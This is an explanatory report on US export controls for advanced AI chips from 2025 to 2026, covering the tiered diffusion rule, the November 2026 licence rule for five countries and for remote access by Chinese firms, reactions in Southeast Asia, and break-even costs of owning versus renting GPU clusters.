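The government's third aim, American leadership in AI, explains better than the other two concerns why a company's nationality mattered so much. Those concerns don't fully explain it, since a Brazilian data centre can in principle have guards, inspectors and secure premises. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced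 models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. BIS added that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead and serve foreign customers.

These aims conflicted. If Washington had wanted only to prevent theft and smuggling, it could have kept nearly all advanced chips in the favoured countries. But it also wanted foreigners to use American AI, and American companies needed land and electricity abroad. Universal VEU was a compromise that let the chips leave the country but kept them with owners that Washington could supervise.

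### Objections from Oracle and Nvidia

Some of the loudest complaints came from Oracle, an American cloud company. Before the plan's release, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president there, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) that the plan would send most of the world's advanced AI projects to China, and in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) he called a later draft "wildly overbroad". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, he argued that the country allocations were so low that Huawei, helped by Chinese subsidies, could take over the markets American suppliers had to leave, as it had done with 5G mobile networks. He also argued that the VEU approvals would not prevent this because they required too much reporting. Breaking Defense (2025) compares the situation to drones, where American export limits arguably helped Chinese manufacturers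 dominate the world market.

Oracle had its own reason to object, because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably exceed the 7 percent limit. Patel and colleagues judged that Oracle was far over the limits and that Microsoft's Malaysian plans would take it up to them. But they expected the big American hyperscalers overall to stay well within the 25 and 50 percent limits, since most of their compute was in the United States. The rule therefore favoured some American cloud companies much more than others, and it was worst for one that had concentrated its growth in a single Tier 2 country.

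The prediction about Huawei was weak in the short run. CSIS cites a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million generally more powerful chips going into American data centres. With so few, China would probably have kept most of them. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 supports the same conclusion. The prediction is stronger over ten years, because shut-out customers would have given Huawei a market to grow into.

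Patel and colleagues argued that the rule amounted to "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, a term that usually means companies have bent regulation to serve their own interests. The limits did favour these three companies over foreign cloud companies and smaller ones in Tier 2 countries. That doesn't show that the companies wrote the limits, and the government had security reasons for preferring a few large companies it already knew.

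Nvidia called the rule misguided, and its vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "sweeping overreach" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia stood to lose customers in Tier 2 countries and to depend more on the hyperscalers, two of which, Google and Amazon, design competing AI chips. Patel and colleagues thought the total number of AI chips shipped might not fall much, because American companies would install many of the chips that local companies could no longer buy, either in the favoured countries or in their own data centres abroad. If so, the rule would mainly have changed who owned the chips.

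The administration replied to such complaints that the vast majority of purchases would be small orders, which were exempt. That may well be true, but most of the chips could still be in orders that were not exempt, since one order for 50,000 chips includes as many chips as 500 orders of 100 each.

### Objections from Tier 2 countries

An American analyst writing for CSIS predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitter, because they had strongly supported US security policy but were still left out of the favoured group. The analyst also expected governments in India and the Gulf to accept the rule in public and resent it in private.

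The grievance is clear from the size of the data centres being planned. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers had proposed an "AI City" of 4,750 megawatts. The 50,000 H100s in Brazil's allocation would draw about 35 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Even the 320,000 allowed to a National VEU would have used only about a tenth of the site's power, with servers and cooling included. Malaysia was on course for roughly 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027, and the Indian company Reliance was planning 3,000 megawatts on one campus. Developers can announce far more than they build, but projects close to this scale would have needed several approved companies as tenants.

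One defence of the rule was that few Tier 2 countries had been about to train the most advanced models anyway. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to try is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. It predicted that richer Tier 2 countries would look for alternatives, including chips of their own design for narrower uses and openly published models, many of them Chinese. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the rule would have partly relaxed existing controls. Their buyers had needed a licence for every controlled chip, and under the rule they could have placed small orders without one.

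National VEU was the US government's best answer to the criticism that the rule prevented countries from owning their compute. It allowed each company up to 320,000 H100-equivalents, a large number by the standards of early 2025. CSIS estimates that the first 100,000 alone would have been about three times the size of the largest American cluster of 2024. A country could have had several such companies, all locally owned, but each would have depended on a continuing arrangement between its government and Washington. Under the guidelines, either government could end that arrangement, and BIS could then revoke the company's approval.

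## What do US export rules allow a country to buy or rent now?

Buyers in most countries can now import American AI chips in any quantity without a US licence. Local buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have not been able to do this since 19 November 2026, but American companies that build there still can. Customers from almost everywhere can still rent AI compute, but large-scale rentals to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country now require a licence.

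### From May 2025 to November 2026

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, which exporters had to start complying with two days later, and that it would write a replacement. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the old text stayed in the regulations, but a Malaysian or Brazilian company could import advanced chips much as it could in 2024.

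Some points were unclear in the meantime because the 2025 rule had also restated older guidance, including whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy chips as freely as its Malaysian competitors. It could not, because a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered such subsidiaries wherever they operated, as BIS explained on 31 May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

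In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau, so officials now judge each application on its merits. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its remote users.

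BIS released the replacement for the 2025 rule on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

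### Two orders for the same city

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in the United States. This exclusion is conditional on reporting. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must submit them.

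Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each order 100 servers of eight Nvidia H200s each for data centres in Johor Bahru. Each order totals 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. The American company's servers can ship as soon as they are ready, and the exporter lists them in its next monthly report. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply to BIS, explain who will use the chips and for what, and wait for a decision. BIS may refuse the application or approve it with conditions. If the Malaysian company has borrowed money for the building or promised customers capacity by a certain date, the delay costs it money.

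The rules still treat selling and renting differently after the servers are delivered. If the American company replaces its servers in four years and wants to sell the old ones to the Malaysian company, it needs a licence because the sale is a transfer within the country. It could have rented those servers to the Malaysian company for all four years without a licence.

The wording may leave some room for local ownership. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". A Malaysian company that bought servers and leased all of them to Microsoft might therefore argue that Microsoft was the end user. If BIS accepted the argument, Malaysian companies could own chips without a licence as long as American companies used them. That would help Malaysian investors but not a Malaysian university that wants chips for its own work.

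How much the licence requirement hurts will depend on how quickly BIS decides on applications and how often it approves them. In early December 2026 the rule was less than three weeks old, so there was no record of either.

### What changed from the 2025 rule

The 2025 and 2026 rules both treat companies differently depending on where they are headquartered, and both are least restrictive for American cloud companies. They otherwise have little in common, as the 2026 rule has no worldwide licence requirement, tiers or quotas. India and Poland, which had reason to object to the 2025 rule, can now buy freely.

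For small buyers in the five countries, though, the new rule is stricter. Under the 2025 rule, the Malaysian company's 800 chips and the Brazilian university's 64 would both have counted as small orders, which needed no licence. Neither BIS's summary of the new rule nor Morrison Foerster's mentions an exemption by size. A university needs a licence to buy eight servers, even though an American company in the same city can install thousands without one.

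Large local buyers are now somewhat less certain how many chips they can get. A Malaysian company with National VEU approval could have planned around a published ceiling that was due to rise to 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. There is now neither a ceiling nor a promised quantity.

American cloud companies are better off than they would have been, because the 7 percent limit that was a problem for Oracle in Malaysia is gone. But cloud companies from allied countries can no longer apply for Universal VEU approval, so a French or Japanese company ordering chips for Thailand now needs a licence, just as a Thai company does.

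BIS also removed the 2025 control on model weights. Whether a Brazilian-owned data centre can hold the most advanced closed American models now depends mainly on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would agree to supply the weights.

The 2026 rule makes it harder for a country to avoid buying American chips by designing its own AI chips and paying a factory in Taiwan to make them. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging companies have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip isn't controlled when its designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Malaysian or Brazilian designer could therefore need American permission for its own chips.

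### Where other countries stand

BIS sorts countries into groups by the concern they raise, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. A country can be in more than one group. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 rule restores the earlier licence requirements for all three groups. Countries outside these groups, apart from Macau and the five newly listed countries, have no general licence requirement for AI chips.

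| Destination | Examples | Local company buying chips | US-headquartered company buying chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group D:5 and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Licence; officials presume denial in most cases but review certain chips for China and Macau case by case | Licence |
| Groups D:1 and D:4 | Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Licence | Licence |
| The five countries added in 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
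| Most other countries | France, India, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Poland | No licence | No licence |

The table assumes that the local company doesn't have a Chinese parent. If it does, it needs a licence even in France. Sales to companies on American blacklists, or for weapons work, can also require a licence in any country.

American companies also need a licence in the Gulf, so they have no special advantage there over local companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Each approval covered about 135,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the 2025 rule's basic allocation for a whole country. Local companies can therefore own chips on a large scale despite the licence requirement, at least where the government is rich and has close ties to the White House. The two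 approvals are weak evidence of what other buyers, such as a public university in Indonesia, can expect.

Countries in the last row may not stay there. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. A country that plans to buy chips over several years may therefore find later purchases harder to make.

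### Why renting was freer than buying

Export controls cover things that cross a border, such as hardware, software and technical information. When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay where they are and only data and results travel. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the legal position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

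BIS similarly concluded that letting a foreign customer use software on a server remotely was not an export, provided the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sending the customer a copy of the program would have been an export.

These opinions date from before the current AI industry, when cloud computing was a smaller business and few people were thinking about 10,000-chip clusters. Under these opinions, a Chinese company that could not import H100s after Washington restricted AI chips could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, and neither party needed a licence. The 2025 rule would have restricted some large training jobs on rented chips, but BIS never enforced it.

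Customers in other countries can still rent as freely as the old opinions allowed. A Malaysian ministry that can't get a licence for 800 chips can rent 800 or 8,000 from an American company in Johor Bahru or Virginia. The new control depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover the ministry, because Malaysia is not in Group D:5.

### The new control on renting to Chinese companies

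The November 2026 rule controls chips according to their use, without declaring that renting one out is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is for a data centre that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). BIS will consider applications case by case. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older opinions considerably but doesn't overturn them.

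The control also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original sale. A data centre that was already serving such customers when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it keeps serving them after that without one, it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

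The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can access, not the size of the data centre. It covers each data centre separately, or several together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as a unit. An operator therefore can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked data centres. Since TPP measures speed rather than work done, the threshold as Morrison Foerster and Wiley describe it would cover a customer with access to 800 H100s for a day but not one with access to 700 for a year.

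The rules exempt recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent many chips in Singapore to decide which products to show its shoppers, but its host needs a licence if the retailer wants to train a language model on those chips.

American cloud companies also have to follow this rule abroad. BIS excuses them from the five-country licence but describes no such exclusion for this rule. BIS describes the rule as covering exports and transfers to overseas data centres, so it appears not to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. American cloud companies may therefore gain slightly from it.

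The legal status of earlier rentals is less clear. The rule contains several assertions about the legality of past data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". BIS could therefore argue that an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had been breaking the law all along.

### A national cluster with spare capacity

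Public clusters are rarely busy all the time, and selling the idle hours can recover some of the cost. Suppose Brazil gets a licence for a national cluster of 2,000 H100s, about 32 million TPP, and offers half of it to companies. The Brazilian subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker BYD wants 500 chips for driving software. That is about 7.9 million TPP, so the operator can accept the job without a further licence under the remote-access rule. If a second Chinese-owned company then asks for 300 chips, the total reaches 12.7 million TPP. Assuming BIS adds the two companies' use together, the operator needs a further licence before it can serve both at once.

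The operator first has to find out who its customers are. Both companies in the example are Brazilian on paper. BIS expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, and the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. A hyperscaler has a compliance department to do this work, but a university computing centre may have to hire someone or turn away any large customer whose ownership it can't trace.

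Many public clusters are too small to reach the threshold. The Brazilian university could rent all 64 of its chips to a Chinese company and still be far below it. But if a dozen universities joined clusters of that size into a national network that moved jobs between them, the network would have 768 chips, just over the threshold, and BIS might treat it as a set of linked data centres. Even then, the network would need a licence only if it made nearly all of its chips available to Chinese customers.

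The rule also applies to clusters in countries that can buy chips freely. A French or Indian public cluster can import its chips without a licence but needs one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. The rule has almost no practical effect on a cluster that serves only domestic researchers, but it has a larger effect on a commercial data centre in Southeast Asia whose owner was counting on Chinese tenants to fill it.

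### The American AI Exports Program

While BIS was deciding what to restrict, another part of the Commerce Department was asked to help American companies sell more AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created the program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Federal agencies can support the packages the government selects with help such as loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance.

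The order allows proposals to sell hardware to a country or host it there, but each proposal must explain which entities will "build, own, and operate" the data centres. Under one package, a Kenyan public body could own a cluster, with American companies supplying the equipment and the models. Another could be an American cloud region in Kenya with some local customers signed up in advance. Hyperscalers make their money by renting out compute, so the packages they lead will probably be closer to the cloud region.

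Selected packages still have to comply with export controls. In Kenya, neither a Kenyan nor an American owner needs a licence, so the controls make little difference to who should own the chips. In Malaysia, a Malaysian owner needs a licence but an American owner doesn't, which gives a consortium that wants to move quickly a reason to propose hosting.

A government that wants only chips may also find the packages a poor fit. It would also be negotiating over American models and applications, and could end up owning a cluster but having to keep paying for services. But a poor country may find it easier to get a loan guarantee through the programme than to raise the money for a cluster by itself.

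### The case for singling out five countries

The US government argues that chips have been reaching China through these countries. Much of the public evidence concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Indonesian officials who raided its office there, during an inquiry the FBI had requested, found unused server racks with no GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

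The Megaspeed allegations and the gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records are good grounds for concern about Southeast Asia. Neither involves Brazil, so they don't explain why it is on the list.

The US also has more than one way to address diversion. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called Malaysia a high-risk point for smuggling in a letter to the commerce secretary, but credited its officials with starting to crack down. He proposed helping Malaysia to find out who really owns new data-centre companies, adding software to chips that makes diversion harder, and clearing such chips through customs faster. Measures like these would have applied to any owner, whereas the 2026 rule relies on nationality, which is easier to administer. An American company would take a large risk by smuggling chips, because its assets and executives are within reach of American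 courts. But an honest Malaysian company has to apply for a licence before its good records or secure premises are considered.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia

None of the four Southeast Asian governments rejected the rule outright in the days after its release. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) cites a joint statement in which Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details. Ang adds that Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a route for American goods to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect operations and investment.

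Malaysia has had the most difficulty with the rule. Even before it came out, the trade ministry had begun checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government asked Washington to clarify the restrictions and said it would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements. By 1 December it was asking the United States which companies in Malaysia were importing advanced Nvidia chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

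That admission supports Washington's case to some extent, because a government that doesn't know who has the chips can't easily tell whether they are still in the country. Malaysia could probably reduce the risk fairly cheaply by keeping a register of importers, which would also give it something to offer in negotiations.

On 6 December, Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as calling the situation "quite worrying", though under control for now. Anwar said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Malaysia and Singapore had begun to discuss a joint response, and Anwar was also talking to other members of the regional bloc ASEAN about a common position.

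Data-centre companies are waiting to see whether the rule changes. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head at the American company Digital Realty, noted the day after the rule's release that it was still interim. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the comments to focus largely on subjects including the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centres. It advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they rent to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

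## When does owning a cluster cost less than renting one?

Owning costs less if the chips are busy enough, but how busy they need to be depends heavily on rents, which have changed quickly. On the assumptions set out below, an owner who can borrow at 8 percent would have had to keep an Nvidia B200, a successor to the H100, busy for about 64 percent of the year to pay less than a typical rent of June or July 2026. By November, advertised rents had roughly doubled, and 32 percent was enough.

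### What an owner pays for

The biggest cost of owning a cluster is the servers, which usually hold eight chips each. The owner also needs a network to link the servers, storage, and a building (or part of one) with power equipment and cooling. Each year the owner pays for electricity, engineers, repairs and spare parts. A ministry that buys a cluster also either pays interest on a loan or gives up whatever else it could have done with the cash. The chips lose value too, because newer models do more work for the same electricity.

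Published cost formulas often leave out some of the costs of ownership. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) counts electricity, annual maintenance at 3 percent of the purchase price, and the purchase price itself, spread over the chip's life. It does not include staff or interest. Its example GPU costs $0.78 per hour of use if it runs constantly, or about $1.11 if it runs 70 percent of the time. *Wattlytics* (2026) models electricity in more detail and credits the owner for waste heat that someone else can use.

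To include interest, turn the purchase price into equal yearly payments, as a bank does with a mortgage:

yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the chip's useful life in years. Add the running costs to get the yearly cost per chip. Then:

break-even utilisation = yearly cost per chip ÷ (8,760 × hourly rent)

The denominator is the cost of renting the chip for all 8,760 hours in a year. If breakdowns and power cuts stop the cluster for 5 percent of the year, dividing the result by 0.95 gives the share of the remaining hours that the cluster must be busy.

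This formula compares owning with on-demand rental. Reserved chips, like owned ones, cost the same whether busy or idle, so utilisation doesn't affect the comparison between them. Owning is cheaper than reserving when the yearly cost per owned chip is below 8,760 times the hourly reserved rate. Neither comparison includes currency swings or the fees for moving data out of a cloud.

### A worked example

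The numbers below are assumptions. A chip costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years, has no resale value and costs $4,000 a year to run. Renting a chip costs $3 an hour.

The $4,000 consists of about $1,600 for electricity, $1,500 for maintenance and $900 for staff. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* puts the peak draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads raise that by a factor called power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The $1,600 assumes a PUE of 1.4 and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

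At 8 percent interest, the yearly payment is $12,523 and the chip costs $16,523 a year in all. Renting it nonstop would cost $26,280, so owning is cheaper if the chip is in use more than about 63 percent of the time. At 18 percent interest, which a borrower in a country with high interest rates might face, the yearly cost of owning rises to $19,989 and the break-even point to 76 percent. A ministry that ignored the cost of finance would calculate a break-even point of 53 percent, which is too low unless it had no other use for the money.

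The $50,000 a chip is roughly in line with the cost of a real national cluster. The British government's Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and has 5,448 chips of about the H100's generation. That is about £41,000 (about $55,000) a chip, including the data centre.

Renting 64 chips for three weeks for the Brazilian university's job would cost about $97,000 at $3 per chip per hour. Owning 64 chips would cost about $1.06 million a year at 8 percent interest. The university would need to run about eleven such jobs a year for owning to break even with renting.

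### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the example | Break-even at 8% interest | Break-even at 18% interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 76% |
| Chips last three years | 89% | Never |
| Chips last seven years | 52% | 65% |
| Electricity costs 20 cents instead of 10 | 69% | 82% |
| Power cuts stop the cluster for 4% of the year | 65% | 79% |
| 20% import duty on $40,000 of equipment | 70% | 86% |
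| Rents fall by 20% a year | 90% | Never |
| Rents rise by 10% a year | 52% | 64% |
| 64 chips and three engineers at $50,000 each | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 chips and six such engineers | 61% | 74% |

How long the chips last and whether rents rise or fall matter most, and the buyer can't know either in advance. Epoch AI gets a similar result for a one-gigawatt American data centre, which would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

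The two are linked, since a chip is worth keeping for as long as people would pay a decent rent for it. Average H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Owning the chip in the example would have cost more than a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour but less than one at $2.35, though only slightly less at 18 percent interest.

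Electricity affects the break-even relatively little because the chips cost so much. For a cluster of 1,024 H100s, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* gives a total draw of 1.57 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2, which a new hyperscale building might achieve, and 2.35 megawatts at 1.8, which is typical of ordinary company data centres in hot climates. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $680,000 a year and adds only 2.5 percentage points to the break-even.

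Unreliable electricity can be worse for a cluster's owner than expensive electricity. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. If each blackout stopped work for four hours, including the time to restart interrupted jobs, the cluster would lose 4 percent of the year. Batteries and diesel generators can prevent most of that loss, but the owner has to buy, fuel and maintain them.

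An owner pays import duty on chips directly, while a renter may avoid it. In mid-2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a list of prices for short prepaid reservations, listed H100s at $4.72 an hour in São Paulo, Jakarta and Mumbai and $5.19 in most American regions. Amazon did not charge Brazilian customers more than American ones, whatever duty it paid on its Brazilian servers. By October the rate was $5.97 in every region listed, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so Brazilian customers still paid no surcharge.

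Cluster size matters mainly because a larger cluster spreads staff costs over more chips, since someone has to be on call whether there are 64 chips or 600. A larger cluster can also serve more groups of users, whose busy periods are less likely to coincide. The table leaves this out because it changes actual utilisation, not the break-even.

### Prices in late 2026

Colfax lists its *CX10860s-X6B2 10U Rackmount Server*, with eight B200 chips, at $417,314, or about $52,000 per chip. Exxact, another American seller, lists a comparable machine at $335,088. Neither price covers a building or import duty. Adding an assumed $18,000 per chip for the cluster network, storage and a share of a building brings the higher price to about $70,000 per chip. Running each chip would cost an assumed $5,000 a year, somewhat more than for an H100 because a B200 draws more power. Over five years, each chip costs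 about $22,500 a year at 8 percent interest and $27,400 at 18 percent, or $2.57 and $3.13 for each hour of the year.

Two other estimates suggest these figures are about right. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight B300s, a slightly newer model, at $1.013 million including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.90 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler pays $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computers, which is about $2 per chip-hour at SemiAnalysis's ratio of roughly 480 of the newest chips to a megawatt. A hyperscaler's costs should be lower than a ministry's, since it buys in bulk and borrows at low rates.

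Rents vary far more than these costs:

| How the customer rents a B200 | Price per hour | Break-even at 8% interest | Break-even at 18% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand, specialist cloud, June–July 2026 | $4.00 | 64% | 78% |
| On demand, median advertised price, November 2026 | $7.99 | 32% | 39% |
| On demand, Amazon Web Services | $14.24 | 18% | 22% |
| Three-year commitment, Amazon Web Services | $6.15 | Owning is cheaper at any utilisation | Owning is cheaper at any utilisation |

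The $4.00 figure comes from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which found a range of $3.70 to $5.90 at the time. The November median is from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. Amazon's on-demand price is from Vantage's *p6-b200.48xlarge*, and its three-year price is from Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*.

The three-year commitment costs about $54,000 per chip per year, more than twice the cost of owning. Even an owner who borrowed at 18 percent and discarded the chips after three years would pay less, about $37,000. Customers who sign such contracts are paying for speed, for not having to build anything and for Amazon's staff to handle failures. Some reservations cost less, and Sarı's median reserved price for the B300 in early November was $5.02 an hour, against $9.32 on demand.

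The rents in the table are asking prices, and many customers pay less. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rentals at specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In the worked example, that gap raises the break-even from 53 percent to 69 percent. Prices differ even more between kinds of cloud company. *AquiLLM* (2026) found September prices for H100s of $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialists and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers. An institution that has to use a hyperscaler, perhaps because no one else has a data centre in the country, has a much stronger financial case for buying than one that can rent from a specialist.

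November's rents may not last. If B200 rents started at $7.99 and fell by 40 percent a year, roughly as fast as H100 rents fell from late 2023 to mid-2025, the five-year break-even at 8 percent interest would be about 65 percent instead of 32 percent. A buyer who expects the shortage to end soon should probably plan on a break-even closer to 65 percent.

### How busy real clusters are

National supercomputers can be very busy. ARCHER2 (2026), the British national service, reported 94 percent utilisation for the first quarter of 2026. It uses ordinary processors, not AI chips, but it has the large pool of researchers and the queue of waiting jobs that an AI cluster would also need to stay busy.

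Chips that belong to individual researchers are idle much more of the time, because people run experiments in bursts and then stop to think about the results. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) predicts average utilisation below 30 percent where each research student has a separate machine. This figure is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

The most detailed measurements come from *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), which recorded the activity of 319 A100 chips at a university ten times a second over ten days in autumn 2024. On average, only 29 percent of the chips' computing capacity was in use, yet users who asked for more than one chip typically waited two days. This happened because the cluster reserved whole chips for each job, and half of the jobs used less than 5 percent of a chip's computing units on average. Some users reserved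 chips for more than eight hours and never used them.

The break-even formula should use the share of hours for which users would otherwise have rented the chip, not that 29 percent, because a cloud company charges for the whole hour even when a customer's program uses a twentieth of the chip. With a two-day queue, that share was probably well above 29 percent. Renters may waste less, though, because someone sees the bill. The study also suggests that letting several small jobs share a chip would be a cheap way to improve an owned cluster.

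A new cluster can take a while to fill. The first phase of Isambard-AI had 168 chips, and TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that almost 60 projects used about 100,000 chip-hours on it between January and early June 2025. That is about 16 percent of the hours available. After the full machine opened in July 2025, demand grew to around 1,000 projects in a year, and every call for applications drew more requests than the machine could meet. If a cluster is 16 percent used in its first year and 80 percent used in the next four, its average use is 67 percent. That is above the worked example's break-even at 8 percent interest but below it at 18 percent.

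### Inference, training and teaching

Steady inference suits ownership best. A hospital system that reads scans all day, or a ministry that translates documents, can predict its load and buy enough chips to meet it. A public chatbot gets less use at night, so it may use its chips heavily for only half the day. Its owner needs other work to run overnight, such as training jobs or batches of documents that can wait.

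For inference, the alternative to owning chips is often a ready-made model billed per query, so whether owning costs less depends on that model's price. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) calculated break-even rates for a transport agency's small GPU. Owning the GPU cost less than using OpenAI's GPT-4o above 8 image queries an hour, but it cost less than a cheap service running an open model only above 309. The agency's task needed 200 queries an hour, so renting would save it money only if it chose the cheap service.

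Sharing chips can affect cost more than owning them does. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* compared three ways to run a coding assistant for one developer. A paid API cost $8,785. Four dedicated B200s cost $10,752 because they were idle much of the time, while a share of the same chips cost $2,560. The study prices its "on-premise" chips at market rent, so it is better evidence for sharing chips than for buying them. It also assumes that 100 developers could share chips as efficiently as one developer's figures suggest, which may be hard if they all work at the same time.

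*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes lower use. It calculates how many months local hardware needs to pay for itself, assuming a monthly output that amounts to about 176 hours of work. These are in effect office hours, and a chip working them is busy 24 percent of the time. That may be realistic for a company, but it is well below the level of use at which owning breaks even with the cheaper H100 rents.

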